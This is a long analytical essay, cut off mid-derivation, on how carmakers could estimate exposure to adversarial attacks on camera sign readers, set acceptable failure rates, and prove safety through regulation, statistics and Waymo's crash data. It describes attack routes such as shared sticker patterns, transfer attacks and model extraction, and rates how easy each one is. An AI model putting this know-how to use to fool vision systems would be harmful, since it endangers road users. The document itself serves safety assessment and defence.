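Nobody can watch ten million hours of video, so a carmaker might train a detector to flag suspicious scenes. Suppose the detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary scenes, and that one scene in a million contains an attack. A million scenes then produce, on average, about one correct alarm and 1,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand is correct, a much lower share than in the earlier fog-warning example, because attacks are assumed to be far rarer than fog.

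The number of alarms is also almost useless for estimating the attack rate. If attacks doubled, alarms would rise from about 1,001 per million scenes to 1,002, a smaller change than a slightly dirtier winter would cause.

Such a detector can still help choose what to review, since checking a thousand scenes to find one attack is far less work than checking a million. A second detector with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the share of correct alarms to about half. Independent errors are hard to get, because an ordinary sign with a band sticker would probably set off both detectors. The 99% applies to the attacks in the detector's test set, and a new kind of attack may produce no alarm.

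*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends a random audit instead, in which staff pick predictions at random and label them carefully. If n audited inputs contain no attacks, the share of all inputs that are attacks is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This method avoids the bias of the phishing study, which could find only pages that had already confused the detector. But showing that attacks make up less than one in a million scenes would take three million audited scenes without a single attack, and the auditors must be able to recognise one. At ten seconds per scene, the audit would take over 8,000 hours, which a large carmaker could afford.

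### Why random noise seldom finds what an attacker finds

Years of ordinary driving do not test a vision system against attacks, even though they expose its camera to a great deal of accidental interference, such as rain, dirt and sensor noise. Images have so many dimensions that accidental changes are unlikely to match the ones an attacker would choose.

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 dimensions. The model gives a different answer beyond a boundary near this point. An attacker who knows the model moves straight towards the boundary and reaches it after a distance r. A random change is almost at right angles to the attacker's direction. On average, only about 1/√d of its length points towards the boundary, so it has to be about √d times as long to reach it.

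Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in 2016 that this holds, up to constant factors, for classifiers whose boundaries are not too curved. For this image size √d is about 388, so if an optimised perturbation must typically change pixel values by 0.25 of a brightness step, random noise must typically change them by 97 steps out of 255, which would obscure the picture with static. Even noise that strong would cross a flat boundary only about one time in six.

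They also considered an attacker restricted to m randomly chosen directions, for whom the factor falls to about √(d/m). An attacker limited to 1% of the directions would need a perturbation only about ten times as long as the best one, which is still much shorter than random noise would have to be.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues looked at the same relation from the other side in 2019. Suppose that a tester adds random (Gaussian) noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, many times over, and that the model misreads a share μ of the noisy copies. There must then be a misread image within this distance of the original:

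distance ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, which is −2.33 for μ = 1%. The noise typically has length σ√d, or 388σ, so the nearest error is much closer than the noisy copies that revealed it.

| Share of noisy copies misread | Nearest error lies within | Compared with the noise's own length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 1/167 |
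| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1σ | 1/126 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 1/82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 1/65 |

Reducing the model's error rate in noise by a factor of ten million, from the first row to the last, raises this limit only from 2.3σ to 6.0σ. The nearest error may be even closer, since this is an upper limit. A camera could therefore run for a lifetime without an error from random noise and still have errors close enough for an attacker to exploit.

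More encouragingly, the result means that errors in noise and adversarial examples are related. A model that often fails in noise is certain to have adversarial examples nearby, so testing with noise is a simple way to reveal this weakness. But both results concern changes spread over the whole image, and neither gives an estimate for stickers on a sign.

### Defaced signs as a substitute

Vandals alter road signs for reasons unrelated to cars' software, and road agencies have to find and replace those signs. Unlike the other sources, the agencies' inspection records could therefore give both the number of physically altered signs and the total number inspected.

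Converting such records into an exposure rate takes two more steps. The share of signs defaced at any moment is the rate of new damage multiplied by how long the damage stays. If vandals deface 2% of stop signs a year and the agency takes six months to replace one, then 1% are defaced on an average day. If a car passes six stop signs an hour, it meets 0.06 defaced ones an hour, or one about every 17 hours. (All of these figures are assumed, and an agency would replace them with its own.)

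This gives an upper bound for one type of attack, because inspectors would count a sign with a noticeable sticker as defaced whatever the sticker's purpose. The bound is very loose, since at 3 attacks per million hours, only one in 20,000 encounters with a defaced sign would be an attack. It also excludes projected images, which disappear before an inspector arrives, and alterations as small as McAfee's sticker. Agencies that list missing signs separately should add them to the count, because stealing a stop sign is the simplest hiding attack.

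The records are probably more useful as test material. A carmaker could photograph real defaced signs and run the pictures through its sign reader. If the reader missed 1% of them, cars in the example above would miss a defaced sign about 600 times per million hours. That is 200 times as many failures as attacks would cause at the assumed limit, even if every attack succeeded. The carmaker would have good reason to fix its reader for ordinary vandalism first, whatever it believes about attackers. But the results on random noise suggest that a reader that copes with graffiti may still fail on a pattern computed to fool it.

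### What a low rate would justify

Several authors have concluded that the threat matters little in practice. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, state that adversarial attacks have posed no significant threat to complex real systems outside laboratories. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can simply knock a stop sign down, and argued for studying attacks that have a plausible motive. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worry little because outsiders seldom get access to their models.

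The claim that attacks are common has sometimes rested on even less evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. No figure in the databases or surveys is close to that share.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* has the most careful version of the sceptical argument, because it works out how common attacks must be before a defence is worth having. A robust model, meaning one trained to resist perturbations, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than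 on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even at:

z = A × p

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it overall. With one attack per million inputs, the robust model may lose only about 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy, which rules it out in practice. Robust training also takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as normal training, according to the survey, which further weakens the case for it.

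But mistakes don't all cost the same. If a mistake under attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives:

z = A × p × r ÷ (1 − p + p × r)

If one input in a million is an attack and a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake (r = 1,000), the robust model can lose about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy before it does more harm than it prevents. At r = 100,000 it can lose 8.6 points, so robust training could well be worth it. Whether it is worth it therefore depends about as much on the harm from a successful attack as on how often attacks happen. That harm can be high because an attacker can pick the junction, whereas a random mistake will usually happen where a missed stop sign does no harm.

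The survey makes an exception for products whose customers could take them apart and recover the model, and recommends robust models there because those customers could then compute attacks with full knowledge of the weights. A car with a sign reader is such a product, so the argument that outsiders lack access is weak for cars.

The break-even calculation also has the weakness of treating p as fixed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that no one can rule out capable attackers turning to deployed systems later. If they did, p could rise within days, while the estimate would still be based on last year's driving. Designers can use past rates of fog or tyre failure much more reliably, because these don't become more common when a car turns out to handle them badly.

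Whether to train a model for robustness and whether to test it against worst-case attacks are separate decisions, though this dispute tends to merge them. Robust training makes the model less accurate in ordinary driving, so a low exposure rate is a real argument against it. Worst-case testing takes the manufacturer some weeks of work and doesn't affect the driver. It measures how often an attack succeeds once someone tries, which a manufacturer can find out before the car goes on sale, whereas the exposure rate depends largely on other people. The sceptics are probably right that most companies should spend little on robust models today, but their evidence gives a carmaker no good reason to skip worst-case testing.

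## Setting the failure rate a safety-critical use can accept

A carmaker needs an acceptance criterion, not just an exposure rate, to decide how good its sign reader has to be. The criterion is a rate of failure or harm that the carmaker must show the system stays below. Engineers usually start from the harm that a regulator or the public will tolerate, divide it among the possible causes, and then calculate the error rate the component is allowed.

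People discussing what the rate should be often cite four official figures. These measure different things, so comparing their sizes means little, and none includes an allowance for attacks.

| Rule | Figure | What it counts | Does it limit misreadings by a model that is working as designed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU automated-driving regulation | 10⁻⁷ per hour, indicative | Deaths | Yes, through the deaths they cause |
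| Guidance for large aeroplanes | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Each type of catastrophic failure | Not directly: software follows a prescribed development process |
| ISO 26262, strictest level | 10⁻⁸ per hour | Dangerous random hardware failures | No |
| EU speed-assistance rule | 90% | Share of distance with the correct limit | Yes, but not for badly damaged signs |

### One death in ten million hours

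*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. A manufacturer must show that its vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which means no more overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The comparison applies within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

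The number appears only in a footnote, where the Commission suggests that 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" when such systems enter the market. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is as safe. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), the Commission's own guidance, describes the figure as only one example and recommends a threshold for each use, so that a robotaxi, for instance, should match the safety of taxis.

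A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death in ten million hours. If a million cars were each driven 300 hours a year (an assumed figure), that rate would allow up to 30 deaths a year.

One good reason to want a lower number is that drivers in fatal crashes don't represent the average careful driver. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could set a more ambitious threshold to compensate. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) went further in its comments on the draft, asking for a criterion that is stricter than the current accident record and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

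A system can also meet an average target while performing very badly in one rare situation. The regulation therefore adds a second test: the manufacturer must also show that, in each safety-relevant scenario, the vehicle adds no risk compared with a manually driven one. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), an addendum to the earlier guidance, sets out this test in full.

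For attacks, this second test could be much harder to pass than the first. Most people can read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that misses the sign does worse than a human driver in that scenario, however rarely it occurs. If an approval authority treated altered signs as a safety-relevant scenario, their rarity would not excuse the failure. It isn't clear that an authority would. The safety analysis has to cover "intentional tampering of the ADS" (the automated driving system) as well as cybersecurity threats, but putting a sticker on a public sign is tampering with the road rather than the vehicle.

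The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted on 3 March 2026, makes it possible for cars with automated valet parking to be sold in unlimited numbers. Approvals had been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The amendment leaves the annex with the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged. For valet parking, at no more than 30 km/h, it adds a requirement that the car avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, with no tolerated failure rate. No number of collision-free tests can prove that the rate is zero.

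The UN's vehicle-regulation forum later adopted a separate regulation on the approval of automated driving systems, in June 2026. The final version is numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The EU figure remains in force alongside it.

The EU regulation covers only fully automated vehicles, so it does not apply directly to the stop-sign camera in a car with a human driver. The 10⁻⁷ figure is still a useful yardstick for the camera because it is one of the few official numbers stated in terms of road deaths.

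### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

For large aeroplanes, European and American guidance on certification paragraph 25.1309 treats a failure condition as catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must have an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure goes back to accident records. Serious accidents had been occurring about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them:

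10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The aviation figure applies to one failure condition, while the EU's road figure applies to everything the vehicle does. The total for all of an aircraft's systems, 10⁻⁷, matches the EU's number, but it measures accidents, whereas the EU's measures deaths.

The guidance averages the probability over a whole flight. If a camera system guides only the landing and flights last two hours, the guidance allows a catastrophic failure in about two landings in a billion. The designer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A system that relies on one camera and one model for landing would have trouble meeting that requirement, however low its calculated probability of failure.

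The figure is hard to apply to adversarial examples for two reasons. First, engineers do not normally assign probabilities to software errors. They follow a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of an error get worse, and trained weights fit poorly into a process designed for code that people write line by line. Second, the guidance covers outside events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but the term "event" is not intended to cover sabotage, so the calculation leaves out someone who paints a false runway marking.

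### What the hardware targets leave out

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems. It sorts hazards into four safety levels, from A to D, according to how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. (The second factor is a share of driving time and is unrelated to the exposure rate for attacks.)

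| Safety level | Target for random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal |
|---|---|
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| A | None |

Random hardware failures are events such as a broken connection or a memory cell that changes its value. A camera unit could meet the Automotive Safety Integrity Level D (ASIL D) target for these failures even if its model missed one stop sign in 50, because the chip would still be running the model's calculations correctly. A supplier's statement that a camera is "ASIL D" therefore gives no information about how often it misreads signs.

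Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish three causes of risk: hardware and electronic failures, covered by ISO 26262; functional insufficiencies, where a model errs with nothing broken, covered by ISO 21448; and security attacks. The methods for hardware are long established, but for attacks on automated vehicles the guidance cites "limited experience" in evaluating the remaining risk and refers manufacturers to UN Regulation 155.

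### Ninety per cent of the distance

Only the fourth figure concerns reading road signs. Intelligent speed assistance shows the driver the current speed limit and warns about speeding or slows the car. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the system must determine the limit within two seconds of the car passing a sign with a number on it. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the approval test covers 250 miles of mixed roads, and a car passes if it has the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance.

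This is a measure of usefulness more than of safety. It also measures more than vision, because manufacturers may use map data as well as cameras. The two-second requirement applies only to signs without significant damage that affects how they look, and the Commission lists vandalism as an example. The best-known adversarial stickers were designed to pass for vandalism, so a car that missed a sign because of them could still comply. In its comments on the draft, ETSC warned that with exclusions of this kind, real performance could be far below 90%, and it asked for a minimum of 95%.

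Accuracy averaged over distance can hide errors where they matter most, such as where the speed limit changes. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. The worst car had the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best scored 98.39% and 90.3%. Even without an attack, all three sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 or 100 mph.

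An attacker would barely affect the distance score. If a sticker hid the speed limit along half a mile of road outside a school, a car's score on a 250-mile test would fall by 0.2 percentage points.

### From deaths to missed signs

None of the four figures is a miss rate for stop signs, but a manufacturer can derive one from the EU's figure. Suppose that it allows ordinary missed stop signs to cause a tenth of the tolerated deaths, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Suppose also that the car passes six stop signs an hour and that one missed sign in 100,000 leads to a death. If m is the share of signs that the car misses:

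6 × m × 1/100,000 ≤ 10⁻⁸, and therefore m ≤ 1/6,000

The car could miss one sign in 6,000. If one missed sign in 1,000 led to a death, the car could miss only one in 600,000. The acceptable miss rate depends on how often a missed sign causes harm, which none of the rules specifies. A manufacturer would have to estimate this from crash records and simulations for the junctions in the car's operational design domain.

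This calculation works for ordinary misses because their rate is fairly stable. The rate of attacks can rise or fall, because attackers may copy a pattern that worked or give up when the maker repairs the software.

### Rating how easy an attack is

Security engineers avoid the problem by estimating how much effort an attack would take. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, calls this attack feasibility. In one of its suggested methods, the analyst assigns points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to the target that an attack requires, with more points for harder attacks. A total of up to 13 gives a high feasibility rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

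The table applies the standard's example scores to three ways of hiding a stop sign. The category for each attack is an assumption, and another analyst might choose a different one.

| | Print a pattern that someone shared | Compute a transfer attack and test it on one's own car | Extract the car's model, then compute an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 4 (up to a month) | 17 (up to six months) |
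| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 7 (confidential) |
| Access | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 1 | 11 | 35 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Very low |

The analyst then combines feasibility with the severity of the harm. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe consequences gets a risk value of 5 out of 5 if its feasibility is high and 2 if its feasibility is very low. The manufacturer decides whether to reduce the risk, avoid it, share it or accept it.

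These ratings help decide which attacks to deal with first, but small differences in judgement can change them. If the transfer attack took two months instead of one, its total would rise from 11 to 24 and its rating would fall from high to low. The ratings can also go out of date quickly. Extracting the model is very hard for the first attacker, but if he posts the finished pattern online, everyone else is in the first column. An analyst should therefore rate the easiest route that would exist after someone had shared the work.

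A high feasibility rating can't be converted into attacks per hour, because it describes what an attacker could do and not how many people try. Meeting an acceptance criterion such as 10⁻⁷ depends on both. Putting a bag over a stop sign would also be rated highly feasible, but very few people may ever do it to deceive a car.

### What Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of analysis a condition of selling a car. It has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, and for each vehicle type it must assess the risks, add proportionate protections and test them. It must also monitor its cars for attacks after sale and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation does not set a tolerable rate of successful attacks.

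It is unclear whether the regulation applies to altered road signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and most of the threats in its annex involve networks, software updates or stolen data. The closest entry is the manipulation of information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a stop sign also manipulates what a sensor collects, but unlike the magnet, it can be placed without access to the car. A company might justify leaving such cases out by arguing, as Mobileye does, that tricking its camera is not an attack.

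The reading that includes signs seems better, because the analysis is meant to find ways someone could make the car dangerous. Until approval authorities settle the question, a buyer or regulator should ask whether the manufacturer's risk assessment includes altered signs.

### Adversarial examples in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy or maximum success rate for attacks.

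Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft. The Act lists the EU's vehicle and aviation laws in a separate part of its first annex and exempts AI safety components of vehicles and aircraft from most of its duties. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. Such rules could require carmakers to deal with adversarial examples, but the Commission didn't mention the Act in its reasons for the March 2026 amendment on automated driving.

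Oddly, this division means that a roadside camera that helps to control traffic lights may come under Article 15, while the camera in a car waiting at those lights does not. The Act lists AI systems that serve as safety components in managing road traffic as high-risk.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 will not apply directly to a car's sign reader on either date.

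### A budget for attacks

Since no rule provides a limit for attacks, a manufacturer has to set its own. One way is to reserve part of the EU's figure for them. Suppose that attacks may cause a tenth of the tolerated deaths:

exposure rate × success rate × chance of harm ≤ 10⁻⁸ per hour

The chance of harm is the probability that a successful attack kills someone, assumed here to be 1%. That is 1,000 times the figure assumed above for an ordinary missed sign, because an attacker can choose a dangerous junction. For the success rate, the test of four cars on a parking roof offers 6.67%. The highest exposure rate that fits the budget is then:

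10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.0667 × 0.01) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The limit is 15 attacks per million hours, but it falls to one per million hours if every attack succeeds.

In the earlier example, a fleet with ten million hours and no recognised attack had an upper limit of 3 attacks per million hours. That is well within the budget if 6.67% of attacks succeed, but three times the budget if they all do. In the second case, the manufacturer can't use the clean record to show that the car is safe enough. The car may still be safe enough, because the true attack rate may be far lower than the upper limit.

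If we account for many cars passing the same altered sign, that limit rises to between 150 and 1,500 encounters per million hours. The table shows how much of the budget each rate would use.

| Attacks met per million hours | Budget used if 6.67% succeed | Budget used if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 100% |
| 3 | 20% | 3 times |
| 15 | 100% | 15 times |
| 150 | 10 times | 150 times |
| 1,500 | 100 times | 1,500 times |

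At 150 encounters per million hours, even the lower success rate would use up the EU's entire figure of 10⁻⁷, which has to cover all causes of death.

The right-hand column is better for planning because an attacker can test patterns on his own car and use only those that work.

The formula treats the exposure rate and the success rate as independent, although attackers will probably try more often if they succeed more often. If the success rate rose from 6.67% to 100% and the number of attempts stayed the same, the harm would grow 15-fold. If attempts also grew 15-fold, the harm would grow 225-fold, and a car that had been using 20% of its budget would use 45 times its budget. A manufacturer should therefore recalculate the budget whenever a working pattern becomes public, not only at its yearly review.

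Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply summing the remaining risks from rare conditions can lead to wrong conclusions, and they recommend combining such numbers with qualitative arguments. The share of one tenth is also arbitrary. In the assumed fleet of a million cars, it would allow three deaths a year from attacks, which the public might find much harder to accept than three deaths in fog.

The manufacturer can still use the budget to set a requirement for the sign reader. If cars encounter 3 attacks per million hours and a successful attack has a 1% chance of causing harm, at most one attack in three may succeed. At 150 encounters per million hours the limit is one in 150, and at 1,500 it is one in 1,500. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that a given pattern works less than a third of the time takes eight independent approaches in which the attack fails every time, compared with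 the three runs on the parking roof. The stricter limits take about 450 and 4,500 approaches. Those runs count only for the pattern tested, so the manufacturer should apply the limit to the most effective pattern a capable team can find, not to the average of all the patterns it tried.

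## Showing a low failure rate by driving, simulation and statistics

The most direct way for a manufacturer to show that a car meets an acceptance criterion is to drive the car and count the failures. The 3/n rule gives the least driving that could be enough, because it applies to records with no failures.

### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the rule to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, it would have to drive this far without a death:

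n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover enough miles to show a low failure rate, assuming no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

Even then, the car would only have matched human drivers. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, demonstrating any improvement would take about 5 billion miles by the same report's method. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive.

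The same calculation gives very different answers for other targets.

| Target | Failure-free operation needed | Time for 100 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| US rate of reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles | About two months |
| US death rate (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| EU figure for automated driving (10⁻⁷ deaths per hour) | 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 mph | 34 years |
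| Catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane (10⁻⁹ per hour) | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 vehicle-years | 3,400 years |

Cars of a popular model together cover these distances soon after it goes on sale. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year (an assumed figure), would complete 30 million hours in about five weeks. But by then the public is already exposed to the risk, which is why Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before release.

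A target for the sign reader alone is much easier to test. In the earlier worked example, the car was allowed to miss one stop sign in 6,000. Showing that it meets this target takes 18,000 signs without a miss, or 3,000 hours of driving at six signs an hour. The stricter target of one in 600,000 takes 1.8 million signs, or 300,000 hours. How much easier the test is depends on the assumed chance that a missed sign kills someone.

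Software engineers faced the same limit long before driverless cars. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't quantify the reliability of such software because the testing would take far too long. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, still require too much testing.

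Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* also uses the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour as its standard example. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they acknowledge that nobody can confirm a numerical reliability that high for software. According to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, this is also very difficult to do by testing.

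An aircraft's software may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but its makers can't show this by running it.

### What Waymo's 271 million miles show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the highest published driverless mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

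| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The rates and reductions come from Waymo. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts that those figures imply, assuming the human benchmark is exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

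The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same counties, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police.

*Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter*, a study on Waymo's site, also adjusts for the hours when the cars drive. It calculates that people driving at the same places and times would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times those of the overall population. Against this benchmark, the cars have 82% fewer injury crashes (interval 77% to 88%). Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 69% to 75%.

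The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 the benchmark predicts, but its 88 front-to-rear crashes were only 48% fewer than the predicted 169. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and also found a 96% reduction at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

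Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' objection that a new car full of sensors will beat an average fleet with old cars and distracted drivers, and that the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles partly answers them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that bodily-injury claims in that study were 92% lower than for the overall driving population and 90% lower than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The study doesn't settle the point about distracted drivers, because people in new cars also get drunk and distracted, and the insurer, Swiss Re, did the work in collaboration with Waymo.

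Infobae also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. This criticism applies especially to attacks, because one that made ten cars run a stop sign without hitting anything would not change any number in the table.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the 68% figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06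 for human drivers. With 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%.

The IIHS results varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure includes only injury crashes, covers a longer period and uses a different benchmark.

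IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system because it requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage. That method covers every company that files reports, but it does not measure how often any of them crash.

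Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because a crash in one has no passenger to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes. This is a good answer, since empty seats probably wouldn't prevent airbags from deploying.

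### Claims the mileage can and cannot support

| Claim | Does Waymo's mileage support it? |
|---|---|
| The fleet has had fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the same areas | Yes |
| It has had fewer serious-injury crashes | Yes, though the size of the reduction is uncertain |
| It causes fewer deaths | Not yet |
| It meets the EU figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | No |
| It would do as well in snow or on unfamiliar roads | No |
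| The latest software is as safe as the whole record | Not without further evidence |
| Its cameras can withstand altered signs | No |

Waymo's total is now very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category, and says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. At an average of 30 mph, its mileage represents about nine million hours of driving. Even if there had been no deaths in that time, the upper limit on the death rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, over three times the EU figure.

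Small samples can also make the results for single cities look better than they are. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, and the chance of their having none is about 15%. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have about ten, so Waymo's record of none is strong evidence that its cars have a lower rate of these crashes there.

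None of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Waymo's crash record is weak evidence about attacks on cameras because the crash reports don't record how many altered signs the cars passed. Waymo's cars also carry laser scanners and radar, and they may use a map to determine where to stop. A manufacturer whose sign reader relies on one camera therefore can't use Waymo's record to show that its own failure rate is low.

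### Starting from what engineers already believe

Engineers usually review a design and test its parts before anyone drives it, so they already have a belief about its failure rate. Bayesian inference combines this belief, called the prior, with the driving record. But the result depends on the prior's full shape, including the probability of very low and very high rates, and nobody can justify the whole prior.

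In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers supply only a few numbers, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues laid some of the groundwork in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), which examines what one can conclude from an expert's claim and the expert's confidence in it.

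Suppose that the target rate is λ₀, and that the engineers have confidence θ, before any driving, that the true rate is no higher than some lower value ε. In the worst case the true rate is exactly ε if they are right and just above λ₀ if they are wrong. After T hours without a failure, their confidence that the car meets the target is at least:

θe^(−εT) ÷ (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−λ₀T))

Clean driving makes the second possibility less likely faster than the first. Setting the confidence to 95% gives the hours needed:

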